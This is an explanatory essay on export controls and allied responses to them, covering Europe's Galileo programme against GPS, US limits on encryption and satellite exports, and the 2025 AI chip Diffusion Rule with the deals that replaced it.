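In late 2000, about six months after Clinton announced the end of Selective Availability, the Commission still asked governments to continue Galileo, arguing that GPS guaranteed neither accuracy nor continuity of service, according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*. Many governments were not convinced. In December 2001 six of them, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, decided to oppose the release of €450 million for development, according to Dombey (2001) in the Financial Times.

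### The Pentagon's letter and the agreement of 2004

A few days before that meeting, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had written to several European defence ministers about the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's planned encrypted service for governments. Europe intended to put the PRS on the same frequencies as the M-code, the new American military signal. The Pentagon had designed the M-code to be separate from civilian signals so that it could jam those in a war zone while its own forces kept navigating. If the PRS shared the M-code's frequencies, the Americans could not jam one without jamming the other. Wolfowitz wrote that the plan would "significantly complicate" denying such services to an enemy, according to Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), and he asked the ministers to pass his concerns to their transport colleagues.

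The Pentagon had a real military problem, and Weeden writes that the EU wanted to sell Galileo as "jam-proof" for exactly this reason. But the letter also gave Galileo's supporters an argument. In a note of January 2002, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission's energy and transport department replied that the letter's main purpose seemed to be to protect an American world monopoly in secure navigation. The officials argued that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. They also complained that an American company would sell the cryptographic processors for military receivers only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported President Chirac's warning that Europeans risked "vassal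 status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects.

On 26 March 2002 the transport ministers approved the €450 million. Weeden thinks that American attempts to dissuade the Europeans strengthened support for the project, and the change within four months fits his view. Europe also faced a deadline. Under international radio rules it would lose the frequencies it had applied for if it did not launch a first satellite by 13 February 2006, and Commission officials had warned that the technical work for a launch had to start soon. After the vote, Germany and Italy quarrelled over which country's industry would lead the project, which held up the European Space Agency's share of the money until at least January 2003. The delay suggests that they valued Galileo for its contracts as well as for insurance.

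The frequency dispute lasted two more years. According to a 2003 American diplomatic cable on Scoop, Canada backed Washington and wanted Europe to move its signal unless it could prove that there would be no interference. Italy hoped for a technical solution. In 2004 the US and the EU signed an agreement under which the EU moved the PRS so that it no longer directly overlapped the M-code. They also agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, so that one receiver could use both, and to keep an open service free of charge.

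Europe therefore got a system that no American official could switch off or degrade from a control room, but it gave up the feature that would have made its secure signal hard for the US military to jam. Europe also wanted to be able to deny service itself, and in 1999 the Commission had written that it must be possible to keep an enemy from using Galileo in wartime. Washington conceded something too when Bush's GPS policy of December 2004 dropped the hope that GPS would be the only global standard and accepted, in Weeden's reading, that it would have to compete. The Americans had refused to share control when Europe had only a proposal, but they negotiated over signal design once Europe had a funded programme.

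Galileo ran late and cost far more than first estimated. Its planners had expected service from 2008, but the first services began in December 2016. They had also counted on private investors, but by 2007 governments had ended talks with the private consortium and accepted that the programme would need more public money, according to the European Commission's *Progressing Galileo* (2007). The EU's budgets for 2007 to 2020 set aside more than €10 billion for Galileo and EGNOS together, including operating costs.

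### Whether Selective Availability caused Galileo

The dates fit poorly with the usual claim that Selective Availability (SA) led Europe to build Galileo. Washington announced in 1996 that it would end SA, offered in 1998 to make this part of a deal, and switched it off in 2000. The European Commission proposed Galileo after the offer, and ministers funded it after the switch-off. Japan's civilians had the same degraded signal, but Japan issued a joint statement with the United States recognising GPS as a global standard and worked on a system of corrections like EGNOS. It later built its own satellites, but for regional coverage.

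A defender of the claim can reply that Europe feared the US power to degrade the signal, and that the US kept this power after switching the feature off. A government planning a system for several decades has to consider what its supplier might do over that time. The decision of May 2000 was one president's promise, the satellites could still produce the error, and the Pentagon was developing ways to block the signal over whole regions. On this argument, lifting a restriction does not restore trust, because the restriction has already shown customers what the supplier can do to them. The same objection applies to the lifting of the June 2026 order, which left the Commerce Department's legal powers unchanged.

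There is good evidence for this reply. One of the Commission's conditions for a joint system was firm guarantees against future disruption. In late 2000 it complained that GPS came without guarantees, although the signal had by then become ten times more accurate. Clinton's private order to keep SA available shows that the worry was reasonable, even though Europeans could not have read the order at the time. The American government also came to treat the unused feature as a problem worth removing.

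The case for Galileo did not weaken when the United States gave up the power to degrade GPS, which suggests that this power was not the main concern. The White House announced on 18 September 2007 that future satellites would lack SA, and the European Commission published its plan for continuing Galileo with more public money the next day. The Commission could not have rewritten the plan overnight, but governments did not reconsider in the following months either. The United States could still jam GPS in a region or turn it off altogether, so anyone wary of relying on it would still have had reasons to continue with Galileo, as would aerospace firms with contracts.

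Lindström and Gasparini, who wrote for the EU's own security institute, doubted the practical case for Galileo. They thought Washington was unlikely to shut off a service on which its own economy depended, and that GPS and the Russian system, GLONASS, should together be enough for Europe's civilian needs. They concluded that fully understanding Galileo required looking at the economic, industrial and political arguments, and cited a Commission estimate of 100,000 skilled jobs.

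SA probably helped Galileo's supporters more as an example than as a grievance, because it made the dangers of dependence easy to explain to transport ministers. The American refusal to share control seems to have mattered more. Kinnock had wanted a joint system, which the Commission thought would probably be cheapest. Ending SA could not satisfy a demand for a share in running the satellites, and European industry wanted the work anyway. Even as Europe hedged with Galileo, Europeans trusted the GPS supply enough to keep buying receivers. The Commission quoted a forecast that the European market for them would grow from $229 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004.

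### The claim about India in 1999

Indian newspapers often give a simpler account, in which India built its own regional system, now called NavIC, because the United States denied it GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. ThePrint states as fact that Washington refused a request for GPS data on enemy positions. GPS satellites hold no such data. They broadcast a signal from which a receiver works out its own position, so any such request must have been for something else, perhaps satellite images. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a 2014 Times of India article for the story and says only that the United States reportedly withheld "vital satellite information".

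Lele (2016), of an Indian defence research institute, found no official public information about any denial of GPS to India during the 1999 Kargil war. He dates the start of work on India's own system to around 2010, eleven years after the war, and its first satellite went up in July 2013. SA was still on in 1999, so Indian users of the civilian signal had the same 100-metre error as everyone else, which may have helped the story spread. Without an official record, the Kargil story does not prove that being refused access leads a country to build its own system.

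### Britain outside Galileo's secure service

Britain opposed the development money in 2001 but later helped build Galileo, and the system's access rules worked against it when it prepared to leave the EU. The EU reserves Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS) for its member states' governments, for users such as the police and emergency services. The draft withdrawal terms excluded British representatives from Galileo's governing bodies and from technical work on the PRS. LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) describes the dispute as increasingly heated. The EU had not singled Britain out, since the United States and Norway, both NATO allies, were also still seeking access to the PRS (Euronews, 2018).

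The British government responded much as one would expect from the usual account of Galileo. In 2018 it set aside £92 million to study building its own satellite navigation system. It dropped the plan in September 2020. Inside GNSS's *The Rocky Road to a UK GNSS* quotes the official statement as referring to "new and alternative ways" of providing the service. SpaceWatch.Global (2020) relayed a report in The Telegraph that some officials now wanted to rejoin Galileo.

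Britain needed a substitute for Galileo less than its politicians had implied. Its armed forces still had the encrypted GPS signal, and its public still had the open signals of both GPS and Galileo. Britain would also have had to pay for a global constellation alone, whereas fifteen governments had shared the first costs of Galileo. The lost trade was harder to replace. British firms can no longer win new EU contracts for Galileo, according to Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes*. The UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme* adds that EU subsidiaries of British businesses may still bid. It also says that Britain does not use Galileo for defence or critical infrastructure, and that most people with a satellite navigation device should notice no difference.

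## Encryption software and satellites: what export limits did to American sales, 1992 to 2014

Governments funded Galileo and took almost two decades to bring it into service. Two American export controls on commercial products drew a faster response because foreign companies could profit by responding. Between 1992 and 2000, the United States allowed its software firms to export only weaker encryption than they sold at home. From 1999 to 2014, it controlled exports of communications satellites as if they were weapons. Both rules applied to customers in allied countries.

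### A strong browser at home and a weak one abroad

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated most encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a State Department licence to export them. In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association to put mass-market programs under lighter rules if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found no technical basis for that limit and described it as probably a political compromise.

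Because of the export limits, Netscape released two editions of its web browser, the leading one at the time. The boxed edition sold in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys, and the edition for everyone else used 40-bit keys. The government usually licensed stronger products for foreign banks' own communications, but a French customer ordering from a web shop got 40-bit encryption.

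A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key is one of 2^40 possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper who has recorded a message can try them all. At a million guesses a second, this takes just under 13 days, and finding the right key takes half that time on average. Each extra bit doubles the time. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about ten trillion trillion years.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, publicly broke a 40-bit key. It protected an order to Netscape's online shop under an invented name, which someone had posted as a challenge. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, Doligez found the key in eight days after searching a little over half the possibilities, at roughly 800,000 guesses a second. Sandberg (1995) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *French Hacker Cracks Netscape Code, Shrugging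 Off U.S. Encryption Scheme* that the break exposed flaws in the export rules. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

The export limit also weakened security in the United States. Americans could legally use any encryption, but most downloaded Netscape's browser instead of buying the boxed version. Foreigners could download the same file, so Netscape gave it 40-bit keys. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, and that the Clinton administration used that reluctance to influence what Americans could buy.

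According to the National Research Council, foreign business customers saw the edition sold in the United States as the standard and the 40-bit export edition as weak. Some rejected American products for that reason, even where the difference hardly affected their security.

### Foreign encryption and the estimates of loss

Foreign firms sold encryption products that American firms could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the old 56-bit American standard. Britain, Germany and Canada made the most. An industry lobby that wanted the controls lifted paid for part of the survey, which did not measure how many copies were sold.

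The German company Brokat is better evidence, because it had customers. It began by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a report by advisers to the US Commerce Department that Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. By then encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less. The export rule had helped Brokat win customers, and the company then sold them other things.

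American firms also found ways around the rule. RSA, which owned the ciphers in Netscape's browser, set up a Japanese subsidiary outside the reach of American export law. Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell a 128-bit product from a Moscow company (Computerwoche).

Most foreign encryption products were separate security programs. In 1996 the National Research Council found very few foreign firms that built encryption into general software, as Netscape did, and concluded that the American export controls had slowed the spread of encryption worldwide. It also read the manuals of some foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted a key of a single character. The council doubted that American security programs were better on average, but a buyer who switched from an American supplier to get a longer key could easily end up less safe.

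American trade groups gave very different estimates of their losses. One survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993. In the same year, the Business Software Alliance said $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. A group of computer makers forecast that by 2000 the controls would put at risk $3 billion to $6 billion a year in encryption products, and another $30 billion to $60 billion in the computer systems sold with them. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

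The losses were hard to estimate, partly because it was unclear what counted as a lost sale. A foreign customer might choose a local supplier because of the export rules or because the local supplier was cheaper, and seldom told the losing company which. Counting the full price of a word processor as lost because of its encryption exaggerated the damage, since people bought word processors for writing. But sales lost to foreign companies that never invited an American bid went unrecorded. The committee still considered even the lowest estimates, a few hundred million dollars a year, significant and likely to grow.

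The rules also damaged trust in the products that Americans could export. From 1996 the administration made it easier to export software with "key recovery", which let the authorities obtain a copy of the key. The Commerce Department's advisers complained that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. They called this a misinterpretation, perhaps deliberate, but admitted that the export rules had encouraged it.

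The US government loosened its limits on encryption exports in stages. It moved commercial encryption from State Department to Commerce Department control in late 1996, eased the rules for 56-bit products in 1998, and announced in September 1999 that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*). The new rules came out in January 2000, and Netscape offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages (InternetNews, *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*).

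### Satellites back on the munitions list

While the government was relaxing the rules on encryption, Congress tightened those on satellites. The State Department had regulated commercial satellites as arms since 1976, and in 1996 the administration moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter system. That February a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the cause. A congressional inquiry concluded that they had given China information useful for missiles. Congress ordered the satellites and all their parts back onto the munitions list from 15 March 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

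Congress was worried about China, but the same licensing procedure applied to sales to France or Japan. The US government rarely refused an ally. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which surveyed 202 American space companies and business units, found that refusals for allied customers came to at most a third of one per cent of all licence applications. The problem was delay, because American firms needed approval before they could hold technical talks with a foreign customer, and the average wait grew from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Some firms turned customers away themselves. One reported in a later survey that it had declined to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products because it could not work out whether the rules covered the magnets.

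Companies in the 2007 survey blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) put the losses for 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion. Of the 3,780 organisations that responded, 995 used the export licensing system, and about a third of those 995 reported any lost sales. Two reported more than $100 million each. The figures have the same weakness as the encryption estimates, because companies that disliked the rules were judging why they had lost sales. Nelson, presenting the Deep Dive survey, did not list export controls among respondents' ten greatest worries overall, though larger firms mentioned them more often.

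### Satellites without American parts

European firms began to replace American components. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's report, the European Space Agency studied the effects of ITAR for a year, and a star tracker, which determines the direction a spacecraft is pointing, was then redesigned to use French parts instead of American ones. American companies also said the agency paid for substitutes and told European firms to find suppliers outside the United States. One exporter in the 2014 survey reported that some foreign customers would pay more to avoid an American supplier.

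In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space began to market whole satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts under American control. Their main attraction was that they could be sent to China, because American rules effectively barred any satellite with American parts from going there, even just for launch on a Chinese rocket. A Chinese rocket launched Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite in April 2005, and that December a Chinese operator ordered another, Chinasat 6B, on the same terms (*Alcatel wins Chinese satellite contract* (2005)). A few European operators also wanted to use Chinese rockets. In October 2011 the French company Eutelsat launched an ITAR-free satellite on one, the first Western-built satellite that a Chinese company had placed in orbit for a Western operator in over a decade, according to Connectivity Business News.

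No other Western maker had a line like Alcatel's ITAR-free satellites, according to *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, and it produced only about half a dozen launches in a decade. The line ended when American rules stopped Alcatel's successor in the satellite business, Thales Alenia Space, from shipping a satellite for Turkmenistan to China for launch. The company booked an American SpaceX rocket instead (SpaceNews). The State Department had found that the ITAR-free model contained controlled American parts, which some American suppliers had sold without the proper licence. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time Washington relaxed the rules.

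### Why the American share fell

The American share of the market did fall after 1999, on each of the Air Force Research Laboratory's measures:

| American share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, high-orbit satellites only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

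High-orbit satellites (here, those that stay above one point on the equator) give the fairest comparison, because American companies launched large fleets of small, low-orbit satellites in the late 1990s, which inflated the American share for a few years. Among high-orbit satellites, the American share fell by ten percentage points, about half the loss implied by the revenue figures.

Hoffner thinks the controls explain little even of the fall in revenue share. The telecom boom ended in 2000 and 2001, two of the companies that had ordered the low-orbit fleets, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt, and a third cancelled its plans. The statistics also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Many of the satellites behind the strong figures for 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered under the earlier ITAR regime, and some of the drop by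 2001 came too early for the new rules to have caused it. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while ITAR was still in force.

The recovery is a strong objection to the industry's case, but the revenue figures include satellites for governments. When the Pentagon buys an American satellite, the American share rises even if no foreign customer has come back. The 63 and 42 per cent figures that the industry often quoted have the same flaw.

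European governments had also invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, which introduced three new satellite platforms between 2002 and 2006, while American makers introduced none. The quarrels over Galileo contracts showed that these governments had their own reasons to support a space industry. Some of the "buy European" preference that American firms complained of was a reaction to ITAR, but the surveys cannot separate that part from ordinary industrial policy. American companies probably lost some sales to allies because of ITAR, especially of components, where a delay of several months could decide a contract, but ITAR does not explain most of the lost share.

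Congress allowed a partial reversal in early 2013. The May 2014 rules moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department, and American firms could now export many of them to 36 countries, mainly allies, without individual licences. Military satellites and some sensitive components stayed on the munitions list. The ban on exports to China remained and covered any American part, however small (SpaceNews). Hoffner argues that keeping this ban made the reform politically possible.

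### When foreigners designed around a control

Foreign companies replaced an American product when they already had most of what they needed to make their own. Cryptographers had published strong ciphers, including a Swiss one with a 128-bit key, and a small firm could build a product around them. Europe had been making communications satellites since the 1980s, so Alcatel had to replace only some of the parts, and even that was harder than the company claimed. Building a complete browser was much more work, and many foreigners kept using the American one with its 40-bit keys.

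Foreign suppliers also needed customers who would pay for products free of American export limits. German banks needed stronger encryption than American firms could export before they could offer online banking, and Chinese operators could not buy American satellites. Most allied satellite operators had no such need because they could still buy from American suppliers, though slowly. That probably explains why European firms replaced single components much more readily than they built whole satellites without American parts.

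The control also had to last long enough for foreign companies to sell alternatives. Brokat won its market during the eight years of the 40-bit limit. Alcatel took three years to bring its ITAR-free satellite to market and another three to launch one, so if Congress had lifted the control after a year, Alcatel would not yet have had a satellite to sell. An 18-day order like the one in June 2026 is far too short for competitors to respond this way, unless buyers of AI models expect another order.

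Customers do not necessarily return when an export control is lifted. The National Research Council warned that a company that had built its systems around one supplier's software would rarely pay to change again, so an American firm could lose much more than a few years of sales from a few years of restriction. The damage was easier to undo in the satellite industry, because manufacturers buy new parts for each design. In April 2026 Thales Alenia Space called American technology restrictions a risk but "not a showstopper", and said that it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States (Space Intel Report).

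## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and its repeal

The Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule favoured 18 countries for AI chips, half as many as the 36 Washington favoured when it relaxed its satellite rules in 2014. Most of America's NATO allies were not among the 18. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The chip limits therefore never bound anyone, though allies had four months to react to them.

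### The three groups of countries

AI chips are processors that can do the huge number of multiplications needed to train and run a model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Until 2025, exporters needed a licence for them mainly if they were going to China, to other countries under American arms embargoes, or to places that Washington thought likely to pass them on. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world unless an exception applied, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

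The rule almost entirely exempted 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies with both their headquarters and their data centre in these countries could import unlimited numbers of chips. Countries under arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could import none. The rule capped imports for the countries in between, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. These included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India.

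### The national cap

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. Each country in the middle group had a total allocation of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 49,900 of these chips, which is why the cap is usually described as 50,000 H100s. The same allocation would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000.

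Every country in the group had the same allocation, which came to roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eleven in Malta.

Buyers could exceed the cap in several ways. Small orders did not count towards it. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Data-centre operators received the most generous terms if they were approved as a "validated end user" and accepted American security standards. A company from the middle group could become a national validated end user, with a much higher limit of its own. A company from the United States or the eighteen could become a universal validated end user and build almost anywhere.

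| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National allocation with an agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user, in any one middle-group country | 7% of the company's worldwide total | depends on the company |

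Universal operators also had to keep at least three quarters of their computing power in the United States and the eighteen uncapped countries, and American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The arrangement suited the big American cloud companies better than it suited their customers' governments, because a capped country could host plenty of AI computing but an American firm would probably own much of it.

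### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the unpublished weights of the most capable closed models. This control covered models trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that it would have been the first export control on model weights.

A capped country's full allocation of 50,000 H100s, running at theoretical peak, would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the peak, so seven to ten weeks is more realistic. A capped country could therefore have trained a model at the threshold if it had put its entire allocation into one cluster, leaving no chips for anyone else. With ordinary buyers sharing the allocation, only an approved operator was likely to train such a model.

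The rule's control on models applied to copies of the weights, so it would not have affected a customer in Warsaw who sent prompts to a server in Virginia. It mattered if an American developer wanted to run its newest model on machines in Warsaw for a bank or ministry that insisted on keeping its data in Poland. Open-weight models were exempt. The first control on access to a model came seventeen months later, with the order of June 2026.

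### How the rule split the European Union

Ten EU members were among the eighteen favoured partners. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on 11 February, lists the other seventeen: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Austria, Portugal and Luxembourg.

Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, and a company from one member state can set up in any other. But American export law still applies to a chip after its first sale, so a German buyer could not have freely sent spare chips to its Czech subsidiary. A Lithuanian firm with a data centre in Sweden would still have been treated as Lithuanian. The EU was also planning to let companies train models on its shared public supercomputers. Of the seven sites it had chosen for this in December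 2024, two were in capped countries, Greece and Luxembourg. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail the whole plan.

The Commission answered on the day of the announcement. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wrote in a joint statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They asked to buy advanced chips without limits and said they looked forward to talking to the next administration. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, objected to the three countries' exclusion from the favoured list, which it said risked "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". The ministers offered to work with both Brussels and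 Washington.

The Baltic ministers' negative reaction is understandable, because the list did not match American alliances. Nineteen of the United States' 31 NATO allies were in the middle group, including Poland, which spends a larger share of its national income on defence than the United States does. Ireland, which is neutral and hosts many American data centres, was in the top group.

The caps would have done little immediate harm to most of the seventeen EU members they covered. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 chips of roughly the H100's class, less than half of one national allocation, and hardly any of the capped members had plans on that scale in January 2025. But in February the Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, and one in Poland would have needed twice the country's cap. The governments were protesting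 partly about the limit on such future projects and partly about being ranked below their neighbours.

American companies objected too. eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* reports that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' lobby, also protested. Microsoft, which stood to qualify as a universal operator, initially sounded calmer, but in late February its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the limits on the middle group. He named Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India among the friendly countries the rule had offended, and argued that customers who could not count on American supply would turn to Chinese firms.

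### The case for the rule

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the official reasons for the rule. It said that hostile states were already using AI, some of it American, for hacking and mass surveillance, that the United States should not "offshore" the technology, and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

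The rule covered the whole world because of the worry about diversion. If an export control names particular countries, a buyer can set up a company in a country that isn't listed, then move again if Washington adds that one. A worldwide requirement closes this route, and a cap limits how much can leak out through any one country even if its customs service is careless or corrupt. Officials could also more easily notice a country that suddenly wanted ten times as many chips as its own companies could use.

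The second concern was where the largest training clusters would be. The Gulf states had cheap energy and plenty of money to attract them. A government with a frontier-scale cluster on its territory can inspect it, seize it, or decide who gets to use it. If the next generation of models mattered for weapons or cyber-attacks, the United States would have little control over machines it had sold a few years earlier. The limits on universal operators were meant to keep most of their computing power in places where Washington thought such a loss of control was unlikely.

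The caps would also have given foreign governments and companies a reason to improve their security. An operator that protected its buildings, vetted its customers and kept Chinese equipment out of its supply chain could have received several times the national allocation. Such an offer is most attractive while the United States has few competitors, which was an argument for making it early. Sam Winter-Levy, in the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), described the rule as an attempt to set export and security terms for the whole market, and as one of the administration's most ambitious economic policies.

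Later events have supported the concern about diversion. In November 2026 the Trump administration itself named five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, all of which had been in Biden's middle group. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also cites reports that Nvidia had made deals worth $12 billion with a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

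### The case against ranking allies

The risk of smuggling does not explain why Estonia had a cap on advanced AI chips and Spain did not. A government that wants to stop smuggling needs to look at customs enforcement and who owns the buyers, and Washington did that company by company under the validated end user programme. The national ranking put every firm in some countries in a lower class, whatever its record. Defenders of the rule could reply that Washington had not accused anyone, and that a country could improve its terms by signing an agreement. But the Baltic governments would have had to negotiate for terms that Sweden received automatically, less than a year after it joined them in NATO.

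The prediction that capped buyers would go elsewhere is harder to judge, because the rule never took effect. Buyers had few alternatives in early 2025. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, could not make enough for China. The governments that complained took the easiest course and asked for a better place on the list, so they could buy more American chips. They did not threaten to buy others. Smith's argument would have looked stronger over ten years. European firms needed about six years to put a satellite without American parts into orbit, and a permanent cap would have given them and Chinese firms a market for their own chips.

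The rule at least made access predictable for allies. It was public and set numerical limits, so a ministry could work out what it would be able to buy in 2027. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for some of the security requirements.

### The repeal

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. According to Steptoe, the administration argued the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributed the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the decision and echoed the department's wording, saying the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

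The allies' protests probably contributed to the repeal, since the administration cited the diplomatic harm when it could have cited only the burden on business. But Nvidia and the Gulf states also wanted the rule repealed, and President Trump arrived in the Gulf to sign investment deals on the day of the announcement. The evidence does not show whether the administration would have repealed the rule if only the Europeans had objected.

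The department took eighteen months to complete the repeal. In the meantime exporters were unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because it had also restated older guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that the leniency did not extend to chips for companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. The department removed the old text, including the control on model weights, from the regulations on 19 November 2026. Washington therefore still had a written but unenforced control on weights, with an exemption for close allies, when it barred all foreigners from two models that June.

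### Deals in place of tiers

After the repeal, the administration negotiated with countries one at a time. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Either purchase would have exceeded the Biden rule's national cap, but not its limit for an approved national operator.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), released on 23 November, announces a deal allowing Qatar up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since the autumn.) Qatar's national AI company can receive 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for American-run data centres in Qatar. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the department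 compares them to its earlier deals in the region.

These deals resemble the rule they replaced. American operators get the larger share, buyers must meet security standards, and the number of chips is capped. Qatar's own company may have fewer chips than the 320,000 that the Biden rule would have allowed an approved national operator, though later and faster chips make up much of the difference. But Qatar negotiated its terms, following an economic partnership that Washington valued at $1.2 trillion, and a small ally without a sovereign wealth fund might well have preferred the published limits of the old rule.

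Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* describes US agreements in October 2025 with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam that aimed to secure minerals for semiconductors and data centres. On the same trip, President Trump discussed cooperation on AI exports with Japan and South Korea but announced no agreement with either.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also set conditions for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing speed and more memory. The conditions give American customers priority, since the exporter has to certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The Biden rule would have limited how many of these chips Poland could buy, and now they were available to China on conditions.

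### The American AI exports programme

The July 2025 AI Action Plan adopted as policy the critics' argument that countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not supply them with AI. It called for the government to help sell them the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The executive order behind this policy, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, lists stronger relationships with allies among its aims.

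The Commerce Department asked consortia of companies to offer complete packages. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, describes the conditions in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from majority American-owned companies. Chinese companies and Chinese open-weight models are excluded. Foreign firms may join, but they can normally lead on chips, infrastructure or models only if the department recognises them as a "national champion", and then only in their own country. If recognised, Mistral could supply the model for a package sold in France, with American partners supplying the hardware, but not for one sold in Belgium.

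Selected consortia get faster export licences, referrals for government loans and help from American diplomats. Several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, have started programmes to finance purchases by poorer countries, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*.

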